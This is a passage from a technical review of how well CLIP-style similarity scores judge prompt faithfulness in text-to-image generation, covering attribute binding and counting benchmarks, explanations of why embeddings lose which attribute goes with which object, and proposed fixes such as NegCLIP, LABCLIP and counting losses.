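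ARO has nearly the opposite flaw, since many of its wrong captions are too easy to spot from the text alone. Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *SugarCrepe*, tested two text-only models, one that rates how plausible a sentence is and one that rates how grammatical it is. On ARO's attribute items, the plausibility model got 83%, while the best of 17 CLIP models got 63%. On the order items, the grammar model got 74% for COCO and 76% for Flickr30k, compared with 45% and 52% for the best CLIP models. Text-only models had the best result on nine of ten tasks from ARO and two similar benchmarks.

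This makes high scores on ARO hard to interpret. BLIP, another image-text model, got 88% on the attribute items, but 83% is possible without the image. CLIP's low scores are easier to interpret, because it did badly even though implausible wrong captions gave it an additional way to get the answer right.

To remove these shortcuts, Hsieh and colleagues had ChatGPT write wrong captions that were fluent and sensible, such as "a girl in a blue shirt holding a pink umbrella" where the original has a pink shirt and a blue umbrella. People checked the captions against the images and discarded any that were true. The team then selected items so that the plausibility and grammar models scored no better than chance. The resulting test, SugarCrepe, has 7,512 items, each with one right and one wrong caption.

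| Change in the wrong caption | CLIP (ViT-B/32) | Best of 17 CLIP models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object replaced | 90.9% | 96.9% | 100% |
| Attribute replaced | 80.1% | 88.1% | 99% |
| Relation replaced | 69.2% | 74.8% | 97% |
| Two objects swapped | 61.4% | 67.5% | 99% |
| Two attributes swapped | 64.0% | 74.9% | 100% |
| Object added | 77.2% | 93.1% | 99% |
| Attribute added | 68.8% | 86.1% | 99% |

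CLIP is good at detecting when a caption names the wrong object, which fits its strong result on FOIL. It is much worse at detecting when a caption names the right things in the wrong combination. On the attribute swaps, which are the most relevant to a prompt like "a red cube and a blue sphere", ViT-B/32 scores closer to chance than to human performance. This casts doubt on swap tests like Golden RPG's.

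SugarCrepe also has a shortcut, described in *BindCLIP* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). A wrong caption made by adding something is nearly always longer than the right one, so a method that favours short captions does well without using the image. Only 35 of those pairs have captions of equal length. This casts doubt on the last two rows of the table but not on the swaps, which keep the same content words. *Flow-CLIP* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a more general check, replacing the image with an unrelated one and keeping both captions. If the model still scores the same caption higher, its choice may depend more on the wording than on the image.

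### Larger and newer models

The 17 CLIP models in the SugarCrepe comparison range from about 100 million to 2.5 billion parameters, and from 13 million to 13 billion training pairs. Larger models and more training data generally improved accuracy. One model trained on a very small dataset scored 50% on attribute swaps, which is chance level. The largest model, ViT-bigG-14, scored highest at 74.9%, about halfway between chance and human accuracy.

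Model size alone does not reliably predict how well a model binds attributes, however. Among OpenAI's seven models, the smallest scored highest on attribute swaps (68.5%) and ViT-L/14 scored lowest (62.3%). ViT-L/14 is the default in Lightning AI's software, so many published CLIP scores may come from a model that is comparatively weak at binding.

In 2026, Song and colleagues retested ViT-L/14, using a version that takes larger input images. It got 61.6% on ARO's attribute items, 53.8% on its relations and 62.3% on SugarCrepe's attribute swaps. They also used *What's Up*, a test in which two photographs show the same objects in different arrangements. CLIP matched both photographs to the right captions for only 4 of 410 pairs. A model that always picks the same preposition fails this test, because that preposition is wrong for one of the two photographs. Their proposed method, which uses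 the model's features for separate parts of the image, raised the number to 17.

Alshehri, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity Is Not Logic*, ran an experiment closer to image ranking. They took prompts that name two things, such as "cat and dog", and used ViT-B/32 to score COCO photographs that contained both, only one or neither. Photographs with both had the highest average score for only 60% of the pairs of things. For the rest, photographs with just one of the two averaged higher. This is an easier requirement than binding, since the image only has to contain both things. The score still helped separate correct from incorrect photographs, with an AUROC between 0.73 and 0.86 for "and" and "or" prompts. But changing "and" to "or" barely changed the ranking of the images (rank correlation of about 0.93).

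The same paper reports 90.7% on a new test of logical words with SigLIP 2, a more recent dual encoder. That result relies on an added step that scores each thing separately and applies the logic outside the model. The test also doesn't cover attribute binding, so the result is not evidence that SigLIP 2's own similarity score binds attributes correctly. On tests that measure binding directly, scaling up has brought scores closer to human performance, but they remain below it.

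### Agreement with ratings of generated images

The most direct evidence about prompt faithfulness comes from human ratings of generated images. T2I-CompBench groups its prompts by requirement, including colour, shape, texture, spatial relations and non-spatial relations (such as one person holding something or looking at someone). The extended version, *T2I-CompBench++* (2023), reports that CLIP scores were similar across generators and did not reflect the differences between them. The photo tests offer the least guidance on average scores like these. For attribute binding, BLIP-VQA, which uses a model's answers to questions about the image, agreed best with human ratings.

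CLIPScore did better on non-spatial relations. For these and for complex prompts, *T2I-CompBench++* ranks it among the stronger measures, though behind two scores based on large multimodal models. *T2I-FineEval* (2025) gives separate figures for five generators. The table shows Kendall's tau between each score and human ratings on non-spatial relations.

| Generator | CLIPScore | TIFA | DA-Score | T2I-FineEval |
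|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 0.03 | -0.05 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Composable Diffusion | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| Structure Diffusion | -0.10 | -0.07 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Attend-and-Excite | 0.23 | 0.13 | 0.34 | 0.43 |

CLIPScore beats TIFA for four of the five generators, and DA-Score, which checks the parts of a prompt separately, beats CLIPScore for all five. The correlations range from -0.10 to 0.44, so the result for one generator is a poor guide to the next. All four scores do badly on the same two generators, so part of the variation probably comes from the images or the ratings. For instance, if raters gave nearly all of a generator's images similar marks, no score could correlate closely with their ratings.

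A likely reason CLIPScore does better here is that the words in such prompts usually allow only one sensible arrangement. If an image for "a person riding a bicycle" contains a person and a bicycle, it is unlikely to show the bicycle riding the person. Colour prompts lack this constraint, because a red cube with a blue sphere is as plausible as a blue cube with a red sphere.

CLIPScore agrees poorly with human ratings when prompts are written so that both arrangements make sense. *A Contrastive Compositional Benchmark for Text-to-Image Synthesis* (2023) applies Winoground's idea to image generation, using pairs of similar sentences that mean different things. Four generators, including SDXL, each made one image for each of 200 sentences, and people rated the 800 images. The reported correlations between CLIPScore and these ratings range from 0.08 to 0.29.

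*Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) compares a wider range of scores with human ratings on T2I-CompBench++ images, and the best one depends on the type of prompt:

- **Colour:** DA-Score, followed by TIFA.
- **Shape and texture:** ImageReward, followed by DA-Score.
- **Left, right, above and below:** VQAScore, which is based on a question about the image, followed by HPS.
- **Depth, such as in front or behind:** DSG, another question-based score, followed by HPS and BLIP-2.
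- **Non-spatial relations:** HPS, followed by ImageReward.

HPS, a preference model built on CLIP, ranked first on non-spatial relations. This shows that a dual encoder's scores can match human judgments comparatively well on some compositional prompts, though an image's appearance may also affect HPS scores.

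## Why the score loses which word belongs to which object

### What the training rewards

During training, CLIP has to pick out each image's caption from a large batch in which nearly all the other captions describe something else. If an image shows a red cube and a blue sphere, its caption may be the only one in the batch that mentions a cube and a sphere, so the words alone identify it. Yuksekgonul and colleagues argue that a model can therefore reach a low loss by treating captions as bags of words, and that the training does little to make it learn more.

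Training can give the model very little incentive to learn which word belongs to which object. Suppose, for illustration, that the right caption has a cosine of 0.30 with the image and each of the 32,767 wrong captions has a cosine of 0.10. At τ = 0.01, each wrong caption gets e⁻²⁰ times the weight of the right one, and the image's loss is about 0.00007. If the batch also contains a caption with the colours swapped, and its cosine is also 0.30, the right caption's share falls to a half and the loss rises to 0.69. Real batches contain wrong captions that match the image more closely than 0.10, but they rarely contain the right caption's words in a different arrangement.

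Yuksekgonul and colleagues shuffled images as well as captions. They cut each image into four rows, four columns or nine squares, rearranged the pieces, and reported only small losses in retrieval performance for most models. They also cite a 2021 experiment in which Tejankar and colleagues trained image-text models on unordered words instead of captions, with little harm to image classification.

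The incentive can also vanish in later training. *Which Negatives Matter?* (2026) describes a run that fine-tuned Long-CLIP for detailed captions in batches of 128. The contrastive loss fell below 0.00001 within tens of steps, even though detailed captions tend to have similar embeddings (the average cosine similarity between two captions was 0.84 to 0.88 in three test collections).

CLIP can therefore do well in training without binding attributes to objects, but this doesn't show what the encoders learned or at which step the score loses the pairing.

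### A small vector example

Suppose a text encoder adds up one vector per word, and the four numbers in each vector stand for red, blue, cube and sphere. "Red" is (1, 0, 0, 0), "cube" is (0, 0, 1, 0), and so on. Then "a red cube and a blue sphere" becomes (1, 1, 1, 1), and so does "a blue cube and a red sphere". Every image therefore has the same cosine similarity with both captions, however good the image encoder is.

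A fifth number could record the pairing, with 1 for a red cube and a blue sphere and -1 for a blue cube and a red sphere. The encoder has to compute this number from how the words combine, because adding word vectors gives the same sum in any order. The two captions then have the vectors (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 1, 1, -1). If an image of a red cube and a blue sphere also has the vector (1, 1, 1, 1, 1), its cosine is 5/5 = 1 with the right caption and 3/5 = 0.6 with the wrong one.

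This works only if both encoders store the pairing in the same place. Suppose the text encoder uses the fifth number and the image encoder uses a sixth. The captions are then (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 1, -1, 0), and the image is (1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1). The cosine is 4/5 = 0.8 for both captions, so the score doesn't show which one matches the image, even though each embedding contains the pairing.

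### Evidence for a loss in the text encoder

Kamath, Hessel and Chang (2023), in *Text encoders bottleneck compositionality in contrastive vision-language models*, tested how much of a caption can be recovered from its embedding. They trained a language model, T5, on three million web captions to rebuild each caption from its embedding alone, then tried it on 18,100 new prompts, ranging from "a cat" to "an orange cat chasing a dog". Many were deliberately odd, such as "a crab lifting a rhino", so that T5 could not guess them from common sense.

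On average, T5 rebuilt 13.2% of the prompts exactly from ViT-B/32's embeddings and 28.5% from ViT-L/14's. The task is possible, since T5 rebuilt 92.9% from the embeddings of another text encoder that Kamath and colleagues had trained for this purpose. However, that encoder's vectors are longer, with 1,024 numbers instead of 512 or 768.

Exact matching exaggerates the loss of pairing because it also counts unrelated errors. With ViT-B/32, T5 rebuilt only 3.0% of the prompts that named a single object. It often added details, turning "a tarantula" into "a tarantula in a hand". Word order is a more relevant measure for prompts in which attributes had to go with the right objects. When T5 recovered all the right words from these prompts, it put them in the wrong order 52% of the time for ViT-B/32 and 56% for ViT-L/14, compared with 50% for a random choice between two arrangements.

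Kamath and colleagues also tested the full models on 600 pairs of photographs whose captions differed by one word, using Winoground's text and image scores. When T5 had failed to rebuild at least one of the two captions, ViT-L/14 got a text score of 0 for 83% of pairs and an image score of 0 for 96%. Random scores would give 0 for 75%. When T5 had rebuilt both captions, the model still got a text score of 0 for 47% of pairs and an image score of 0 for 59%. They conclude that being able to recover a caption from its embedding is necessary but not sufficient for the model to match it well.

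The gap is clear in one of their models, a version of CLIP whose text encoder started out as the language model RoBERTa. T5 rebuilt 92.3% of the left-and-right prompts, such as "a cat on the left", from this model's text embeddings. On the corresponding photographs, the model's text score was 10% and its image score was 1%. The text embedding contained the position, but the comparison with the image made almost no use of it.

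### Evidence for a mismatch between the encoders

Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, looked for pairing information in each encoder separately. They used linear probes, which are classifiers that compute a weighted sum of an embedding's numbers for each possible answer and choose the answer with the highest sum. One probe, for example, predicts the colour of the cube. CLIP's weights stay fixed, so the probe can use only what the embedding already contains.

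Their main tests used computer-rendered scenes with two objects. One set, in the style of the CLEVR dataset, has three shapes in eight colours. The other, PUG:SPARE, has 12 kinds of animal in eight colours. The test scenes showed combinations that were absent from the probes' training, although each coloured object had appeared there with other partners. These are the results for ViT-L/14:

| Test | CLEVR shapes | PUG:SPARE animals |
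|---|---|---|
| CLIP chooses between the right and the swapped caption | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| Probe names an object's colour from the image embedding | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Probe names an object's colour from the text embedding | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CLIP chooses between the captions after a linear correction | 0.95 | 0.94 |

Koishigarina and colleagues compare the probes with a chance level of 0.12, or one in eight colours. A tougher comparison is a probe that detects which two colours are present and guesses between them. It would be right about 56% of the time in the CLEVR scenes, since one combination in eight has two objects of the same colour. Koishigarina and colleagues also trained control encoders to report which colours occurred without linking them to objects. Probes on these encoders reached 0.66 for images and 0.85 for text. CLIP's results are clearly higher, but the text control shows that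 an embedding can contain a good deal of information about which colour belongs to which object, even when its training never required it.

A search task gave further evidence that CLIP's image embeddings record which colour belongs to which shape. Each scene contained many green spheres and red cubes, and half the scenes also contained one red sphere, which added no new colour or shape. A linear classifier on the embeddings detected the red sphere with more than 80% accuracy in scenes of up to 35 objects. When CLIP compared the same images with captions, it did no better than guessing.

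LABCLIP, the linear correction in the last row of the table, multiplies every text embedding by one learned matrix before taking the cosine and leaves both encoders unchanged. In the six-number example, a matrix could move the fifth number into the sixth position, where the image encoder stores the pairing. The probes' weights suggest that something similar happens in CLIP. On the CLEVR scenes, the cosine between the image and text probes' weights rose from 0.20 before the correction to 0.75 after it.

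Koishigarina and colleagues trained most versions of the matrix with deliberately swapped captions, but some without. On the CLEVR scenes, accuracy was still 0.95 without them. With only 192 combinations of objects and colours, an ordinary batch probably contains many swapped pairs by accident. COCO captions rarely provide such pairs. A matrix for ViT-B/32 trained on ordinary COCO captions scored 0.64 on ARO's attribute items, compared with 0.63 for plain CLIP and 0.69 when the training included swapped captions. This fits the argument about what the training rewards.

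The correction largely fails on pairs of colour and shape that were missing from training. LABCLIP scored 1.29% on a similar set of scenes where certain pairs, such as brown cubes, were left out of training. When every pair appeared somewhere in training, it scored 94.3%. The matrix seems to have learned particular combinations of colour and shape rather than a general rule for attaching any colour to any object.

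### The argument that cosine similarity cannot do it

Kang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Is CLIP ideal?*, make a stronger claim. They set out four conditions for an ideal space of image and text embeddings, all vectors of length 1 compared by their cosine:

- **Content.** An image is closer to the name of an object it shows than to the name of an absent one, and images of the same object with different attributes are closer to each other than to images of another object.
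- **Attribute binding.** Images with the same objects and attributes in different pairings have different embeddings.
- **Spatial relations.** Embeddings differ when objects change places, and images that share a position or relation are closer than those that don't.
- **Negation.** A text and its negation are far apart, with further requirements on how negated texts relate to one another.

According to the abstract, no such space can meet any two of these conditions at once. The proofs show only that a space that meets the content condition cannot meet any of the other three.

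The proof for attribute binding starts with an image of two objects, *x* and *y*. Kang and colleagues look for the vector that is as close as possible to the vectors of *x* and *y* and as far as possible from those of all other objects. If the vectors of all the objects add up to roughly zero, the best choice is the sum of the two, scaled to length 1:

$$\mathbf{i}(x,y)=\frac{\mathbf{i}(x)+\mathbf{i}(y)}{\|\mathbf{i}(x)+\mathbf{i}(y)\|}$$

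Next they add attributes. Giving object *x* the attribute *a* is assumed to shift its vector slightly towards the text vector of *a*, so that $\mathbf{i}(x_a)=(1-\delta)\,\mathbf{i}(x)+p\,\mathbf{t}(a)$, where δ is small and *p* is the size of the shift. They choose objects that suit both attributes equally well, such as a car and a ball that could each be red or black. The shift *p* is then the same for both objects, as is the shift *q* for the attribute *b*. Leaving out the scaling, an image of *x* with *a* and *y* with *b* has the vector

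$$(1-\delta)\left[\mathbf{i}(x)+\mathbf{i}(y)\right]+p\,\mathbf{t}(a)+q\,\mathbf{t}(b)$$

Swapping the attributes doesn't change the sum, so the two images have identical embeddings, as in the example of adding word vectors.

The argument depends on two assumptions that the conditions don't require. One is that a two-object image must have the best possible vector, but the content condition requires only that present objects score above absent ones. The five-number vectors in the earlier example meet both the content and binding requirements, at least for red and blue cubes and spheres. The vector for an image of a red cube and a blue sphere is closer to "cube" than to the name of an absent object, and swapping the colours changes it. The fifth number makes the image's vector differ from the sum of its parts.

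The other assumption, which Kang and colleagues call strong, is that an attribute shifts every object in the same direction. If red shifted cubes and spheres differently, the two sums could differ. To check this, they added random noise to the vectors and found that the swapped images still had a cosine of about 1. But the condition requires only a cosine below 1, so a small difference can be enough. If the fifth number in the example were 0.2 for one image and -0.2 for the other, the images would have a cosine of 0.98, and each would still match its own caption better. Random noise is also a poor substitute for a consistent difference that an encoder could learn. The proof therefore rules out embeddings built by adding objects and attributes in this way, but not every possible set of vectors.

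### Where the explanations conflict and where they fit together

LABCLIP re-projects CLIP's embeddings and raised accuracy on swapped captions from 0.58 to 0.95, although Kang and colleagues conclude that neither retraining CLIP nor re-projecting its embeddings can solve the problem. CLIP's actual embeddings of swapped scenes must differ from each other, or the probes would fail.

Kang and colleagues tried fine-tuning CLIP and training a small network to score its embeddings, but both approaches stayed near chance on spatial relations. They trained on synthetic scenes. When Koishigarina and colleagues trained their matrix on half of What's Up, a test of spatial relations, accuracy on the other half rose from 0.31 to 0.54. The difference in training data may explain the different results.

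The additive picture is more accurate as an approximate description of CLIP. When Alshehri and colleagues scored photographs against prompts such as "cat and dog", the score for the full prompt followed the average of the scores for the two concepts alone (rank correlation 0.82) more closely than the lower of the two (0.74). The lower score would be a better guide to whether both concepts were present. Kang and colleagues found that a photograph's cosine with the name of any one object falls as the number of objects in the photograph rises. Beyond six to eight objects, it was about as low as the cosine for images of random noise.

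In the tests of the text encoder, T5 got the order wrong about half the time while the linear probes were almost perfect, but T5 had a much harder task. Each probe had to choose among eight colours in sentences with a fixed pattern, after training on sentences of the same kind. T5 had to produce whole sentences about unfamiliar scenes after training on ordinary web captions. It may also have replaced odd sentences with likelier ones, as Kamath and colleagues acknowledge. CLIP's text embeddings could therefore contain the pairing in a form that takes targeted training to extract. LABCLIP's failure on unseen pairs also suggests this.

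The evidence best supports a combination of these explanations. CLIP's embeddings mostly reflect which objects and attributes are present. They also contain some information about which attribute belongs to which object, but the image and text encoders represent it differently. CLIPScore takes the cosine of the embeddings as they are, so information that only a trained probe or matrix can extract has little effect on the score.

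### Training on hard negatives

The most direct fix is to add the missing captions to the training batch. Yuksekgonul and colleagues did this when they fine-tuned ViT-B/32 on COCO to make NegCLIP. For each caption, a program made a hard negative by swapping nouns, adjectives, verb phrases or other parts. They trained the model to match each image to its own caption better than to any other caption or hard negative in the batch. For each image, they also added a similar one, chosen from its three nearest neighbours.

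NegCLIP raised accuracy on ARO's attribute items from 62% to 71%. It raised the average on relations from 59% to 80%, while the same fine-tuning without hard negatives reached 64%. The gains on word order were larger, from 46% to 86% on COCO captions, but those test items resemble the captions NegCLIP trained on. Koishigarina and colleagues measured an increase from 62% to 75% on SugarCrepe's swapped captions.

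The improvement was uneven. Accuracy on "to the left of" and "to the right of" stayed at 50%, and accuracy on "behind" fell from 56% to 29%. Most of that fall probably came from fine-tuning on COCO, since the version fine-tuned without hard negatives scored 34%. Kang and colleagues tested binding in rendered scenes, where guessing gives 25%, and measured 21.8% for NegCLIP and 22.2% for the original model. Training on swapped COCO captions evidently did not carry over to simple coloured shapes.

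Training on hard negatives can also make a model reject correct captions. Every altered caption in NegCLIP's training is wrong, so a model can lower its loss by penalising altered wording in general. In *The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality* (2024), Kamath, Hsieh, Chang and Krishna found that models trained on hard negatives also tended to reject hard positives, which are captions reworded without a change in meaning. An image grader with this flaw could give the same picture quite different scores for two prompts that ask for the same thing. One safeguard is to include harmless rewordings in the training, as Kang and colleagues did for their own method by treating both "red cow and purple ghost" and "purple ghost and red cow" as correct.

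### Comparing words with parts of the image

Other repairs use the vectors CLIP computes for each image patch and text token before it produces its final embeddings. A simple method finds the best-matching patch for each word and averages the match scores. Song and colleagues tried several versions of this, and all did worse than ordinary CLIP on SugarCrepe. The method checks whether the image contains something red and something cubic, but not whether they are the same object.

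Kang and colleagues train a small network that takes the whole table of word-patch similarities as input. Their method, DCSM, uses a table with 30 rows for text tokens and 197 columns for the image. It replaces each row for a word such as "left" or "not" with a fixed pattern, because CLIP's own similarities for such words carry little useful information. On the rendered scenes where NegCLIP failed, DCSM scored 39.9%, compared with 20.2% for the CLIP model it builds on. Natural sentences are harder for DCSM. After GPT-4o-mini simplified the captions, an open-vocabulary version scored 63.8% on SugarCrepe's object swaps, compared with 60.2% for CLIP.

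BindCLIP, the method of Song and colleagues, assigns words to image patches and limits how much weight each word can distribute and each patch can receive. Assigning both "red" and "blue" to the same region therefore incurs a penalty. Accuracy on SugarCrepe's attribute swaps rose from 62.3% to 65.5%, but the 95% confidence interval for the gain, -0.45 to 6.61 points, includes zero.

Song and colleagues tested what the assignment of words to image patches contributes by removing the links between particular words and patches while keeping the total weight of each. Accuracy fell by 0.97 points on ARO's relation items but rose by 0.88 points on its attribute items. The assignment therefore helps with spatial arrangement but does not explain the gain on attributes.

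Flow-CLIP, by Wei and colleagues, combines a matrix like LABCLIP's with a correction for individual words. It adjusts each word's vector using the image patches that match it best, then measures whether the adjustment strengthens or weakens the match with the whole image. It adds the average change to the ordinary score. Wei and colleagues found that the matrix alone produced much of the improvement on word order, and that training with the word-level correction further improved binding. Their method corrected some binding errors but introduced new spatial ones.

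The table compares results on ARO's attribute items, where random guessing scores 50%. The starting figures differ because the teams used different CLIP models or ran their own baselines.

| Method | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | A cost or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| NegCLIP | 62% | 71% | ImageNet accuracy falls from 56% to 53% |
| LABCLIP, trained on COCO | 63% | 69% | ImageNet accuracy falls from 56% to 46% |
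| DCSM, trained on COCO | 61.8% | 68.1% | Accuracy at naming flowers falls from 67.7% to 43.7% |
| BindCLIP | 61.6% | 63.5% | Needs two captions for the same image |

The losses on ImageNet, a standard test of recognising single objects, matter for prompt faithfulness because a score that matches colours to objects better but recognises fewer objects may be no better overall.

Alshehri and colleagues score each concept separately and apply the logic outside the model. Their method reached 85.5% on their test of logical words, compared with 73.2% for the best fine-tuned model. It needs no training, but they tested it only on prompts with one or two concepts. Splitting "a red cube and a blue sphere" into two phrases would not solve binding, because CLIP can give "a red cube" a high score when the cube is blue and something else is red. Kang and colleagues give the example of "a purple sphere",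 which has a very high cosine similarity with an image of a purple cube and a yellow sphere.

### Use on generated images

The reported tests of NegCLIP, LABCLIP, DCSM and BindCLIP used photographs or rendered scenes. Most measured whether the method chose the correct caption for an image, and none compared the method's scores with human ratings of images from a text-to-image model.

BindCLIP is especially hard to use for ranking images because it outputs a preference between two captions. Grading a generated image with it would require a wrong version of every prompt, as in Golden RPG's swap test. The other three can score one image against one prompt, but being better at choosing captions does not necessarily make them better at ranking images, as in the earlier example of the dogs in hats.

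The 600 photograph pairs of Kamath and colleagues offer some evidence on this point, because the image score tests whether a model picks the right picture for a caption. NegCLIP raised ViT-B/32's image score from 74% to 95% for adjectives describing one object, and from 43% to 70% for verbs linking two. When the caption placed one object to the left or right of another, the image score was 4% with ViT-B/32 and 3% with NegCLIP.

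## Counting objects

Counting, like attribute binding, requires more than knowing which things are in a picture. Images of two dogs and of five dogs both match "dogs", but only the second matches "five dogs". CLIP does poorly at both choosing captions and ranking images when the right answer depends on a number, but for partly different reasons.

### Choosing the caption with the right number

*Teaching CLIP to Count to Ten* (Paiss, Ephrat and colleagues, 2023) introduced CountBench, a set of 540 web images with 60 for each number from two to ten. Each image comes with nine versions of its caption that differ only in the number. A model gets an image right if it scores the caption with the true number highest, so guessing would succeed 11% of the time. ViT-B/32 got 171 images right, or 31.67%.

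CLIP also tends to favour particular numbers. *Can CLIP Count Stars?* (2024) tested nine of OpenAI's CLIP models for this bias, using number words and computer-drawn images of circles. *CountVideoBench* (2026), which reviews the earlier research, says that CLIP's answers cluster on a few common numbers for all kinds of object. CountBench contains each number equally often, so a model with this bias will miscount many of the images.

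### Why web captions teach little about numbers

Captions that correctly count the objects in an image are rare. Paiss and colleagues found about 200,000 suitable images in a collection of 400 million, or one in 2,000. They looked for captions with a number word from "two" to "ten". They then used an object detector to check that the image contained that many objects of one kind, since number words often don't refer to visible objects, as in "two hours from Paris".

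Suitable images are rarest for large numbers. In *[Re] Teaching CLIP to Count to Ten*, Mestha, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) repeated the search on about 2 million images and found roughly 2,000 suitable ones, including fewer than 20 for each number from seven to ten.

Even captions with correct counts do little to teach CLIP to count, just as ordinary captions do little to teach it attribute binding. The number in "four parrots on a branch" would matter only if the batch also contained a caption like "seven parrots on a branch". *CountVideoBench* makes the same criticism of SigLIP and other encoders trained on image-text pairs.

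### Adding a counting loss

Paiss and colleagues supplied the missing comparison. For each counting image, a program made a false caption by replacing the number with a random wrong one. Write $s(I_k,T_k)$ for the similarity between image *k* and its true caption, and $s(I_k,T'_k)$ for its similarity to the false one. With *N* counting images in a batch, the added loss is

$$L_{\text{count}}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\log\frac{e^{s(I_k,T_k)}}{e^{s(I_k,T_k)}+e^{s(I_k,T'_k)}}$$

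An image adds 0.69 to the counting loss when its true and false captions score the same, and less as the true caption's score rises above the false one's. The two captions differ only in the number, so the model can lower this loss only by responding to the number. Training minimised the sum of this loss and CLIP's ordinary one. Each batch had 32,768 pairs, and one in 32 was a counting pair. The false captions were used only in the counting loss, which compared each with a single true caption, because in the ordinary loss they would have had little effect among thousands of others.

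Accuracy on CountBench more than doubled, to 75.93%, and the model kept its overall performance on common benchmarks. The table compares this with other attempts. BASIC-S is another dual encoder.

| Model | Additional training | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 (Paiss and colleagues) | Counting loss, about 200,000 counting images | 31.67% | 75.93% |
| BASIC-S (Paiss and colleagues) | Counting loss, about 200,000 counting images | 17.97% | 69.02% |
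| CLIP ViT-B/32 (Mestha and colleagues) | Variants of the counting loss, about 2,000 counting images | 27.5% | 28.9% at best |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 (VisMin) | 64,392 examples with small changes to image and caption | 33.65% | 49.84% |

The replication by Mestha and colleagues used far less data and batches of only five pairs. Its best result came from trying 11 configurations and picking the best point in each training run. By the end of training, all 11 were less accurate than at the start. This is weak evidence about the original method at full scale, but it suggests that the loss needs many examples to work. The replication's lower starting accuracy may be partly due to missing images, since at least 30 of the 540 were no longer online.

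The last row comes from *VisMin* (Awal, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2024). About 10,000 of its training examples concerned counting, and both the images and the captions came in pairs that differed in one respect. Before this training, the larger ViT-L/14 was hardly better than ViT-B/32, so model size alone does not seem to solve the problem.

### Counting in newer models

*[De|Re]constructing VLMs' Reasoning in Counting* (Alghisi, Roccabruna and colleagues, 2025) used simpler images, with one to nine identical, non-overlapping shapes on a black background. Each model had to choose among the nine answers. A version of ViT-L/14 was right 20.5% of the time, compared with 11.1% for guessing. CoCa, a dual encoder that also learned to write captions, reached 48.2%. A model that compares two separate embeddings can therefore still have some ability to count.

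However, CoCa's accuracy fell from about 59% to 9.5% when Alghisi and colleagues added nine shapes of another kind and asked only about magenta circles. Most generated images also contain objects that the prompt doesn't count, so they are closer to this harder condition.

Newer dual encoders do better on compositional tests in general. In *CompoSET* (2026), a benchmark of small controlled changes, the largest SigLIP 2 model tested scored 13.9 and ViT-B/32 scored 4.4. These are overall scores, so they don't show whether counting improved.

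Some models that generate answers to questions count much better. *Counting Circuits* (2026) reports 88% for Qwen3-VL-8B on CountBenchQA, a question-answering version of CountBench. But the older LLaVA-1.5-7B got only 42%, so being able to answer questions doesn't guarantee good counting either.

### From captions to images

A model that fails at caption choice may still rank images correctly. Here is an invented example of a score that favours the word "two":

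| | "two dogs" | "six dogs" |
|---|---|---|
| image of two dogs | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| image of six dogs | 0.30 | 0.28 |

"Two dogs" scores higher for both images, so the image of six dogs gets the wrong caption. But in each column, where the caption is the same, the matching image scores higher. A bias toward certain number words can change which caption an image gets, but not how images rank for one prompt. A bias toward certain images can change that ranking without affecting the choice of caption. CountBench tests only the choice of caption, so it can't show how well CLIPScore ranks images by their number of objects.

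Paiss and colleagues provide some evidence from image search, where the original CLIP often returned images with the wrong number of objects when asked for more than three. *VisMin* is a more controlled test with 589 counting items. A generator draws a scene from a planned layout, and a second program removes one or more objects, leaving two nearly identical images with different counts. People then check the images and captions. Awal and colleagues tested CLIP and other models on matching an image to a caption and a caption to an image, and found considerable room for improvement in counting.

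### The TIA2 benchmark

The most detailed evidence on ranking generated images by count comes from Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-Aware Reward Optimization for Fine-Tuning Text-to-Image Models*. They built the Text-Image Alignment Assessment benchmark, or TIA2, to examine scores that researchers use as rewards when fine-tuning image generators. It has 550 prompts in three sets:

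- 150 counting prompts, which combine 25 kinds of object with the numbers one to six, such as "a realistic photo of four deer";
- 300 composition prompts, one for every possible pair of the same 25 objects, such as "a realistic photo of a deer and a truck";
- 100 mixed prompts from existing collections, covering colours, styles, locations, written text and other requirements.

Stable Diffusion 2.1 made 50 images for each prompt, 27,500 in all. Three people labelled each image good or bad, or skipped it if they couldn't decide. An image counted as good if at least two people labelled it good. On the counting prompts, 43% of images counted as good.

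Kim and colleagues calculated the AUROC for each prompt separately and then averaged the results, leaving out prompts whose images all had the same label. This tests ranking only among images for the same prompt. CLIP here means ViT-B/32, and BLIP-2 is another image-text model.

| Score | Counting | Pairs of objects | Mixed prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.595 | 0.717 | 0.671 |
| BLIP-2 | 0.565 | 0.613 | 0.683 |
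| ImageReward | 0.657 | 0.774 | 0.761 |
| PickScore | 0.731 | 0.785 | 0.747 |
| TextNorm | 0.807 | 0.844 | 0.788 |

PickScore's lead over CLIP may not be entirely due to its training on human choices, because PickScore builds on ViT-H/14, a much larger CLIP model.

TextNorm, Kim and colleagues' own method, compares an image's score for "three dogs" with its scores for alternatives such as "two dogs" and "four dogs". It gives the image a high value only if the requested prompt scores clearly higher than the alternatives. The version in the table combines ImageReward and PickScore. Kim and colleagues lightly tuned its settings on the benchmark, which may slightly inflate its results.

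### What an AUROC of 0.595 means

Each counting prompt has 50 images. On average, CLIP scores a randomly chosen correct image higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one for the same prompt about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

An AUROC of 0.595 is little help in choosing a single image. Suppose half of a generator's images show the right number of objects, and somebody makes two and keeps the one with the higher score. Both images are right a quarter of the time, and only one is right half the time. The kept image is therefore right with probability 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.595, or about 55%, compared with 50% without the score. PickScore's AUROC of 0.731 would give about 62%.

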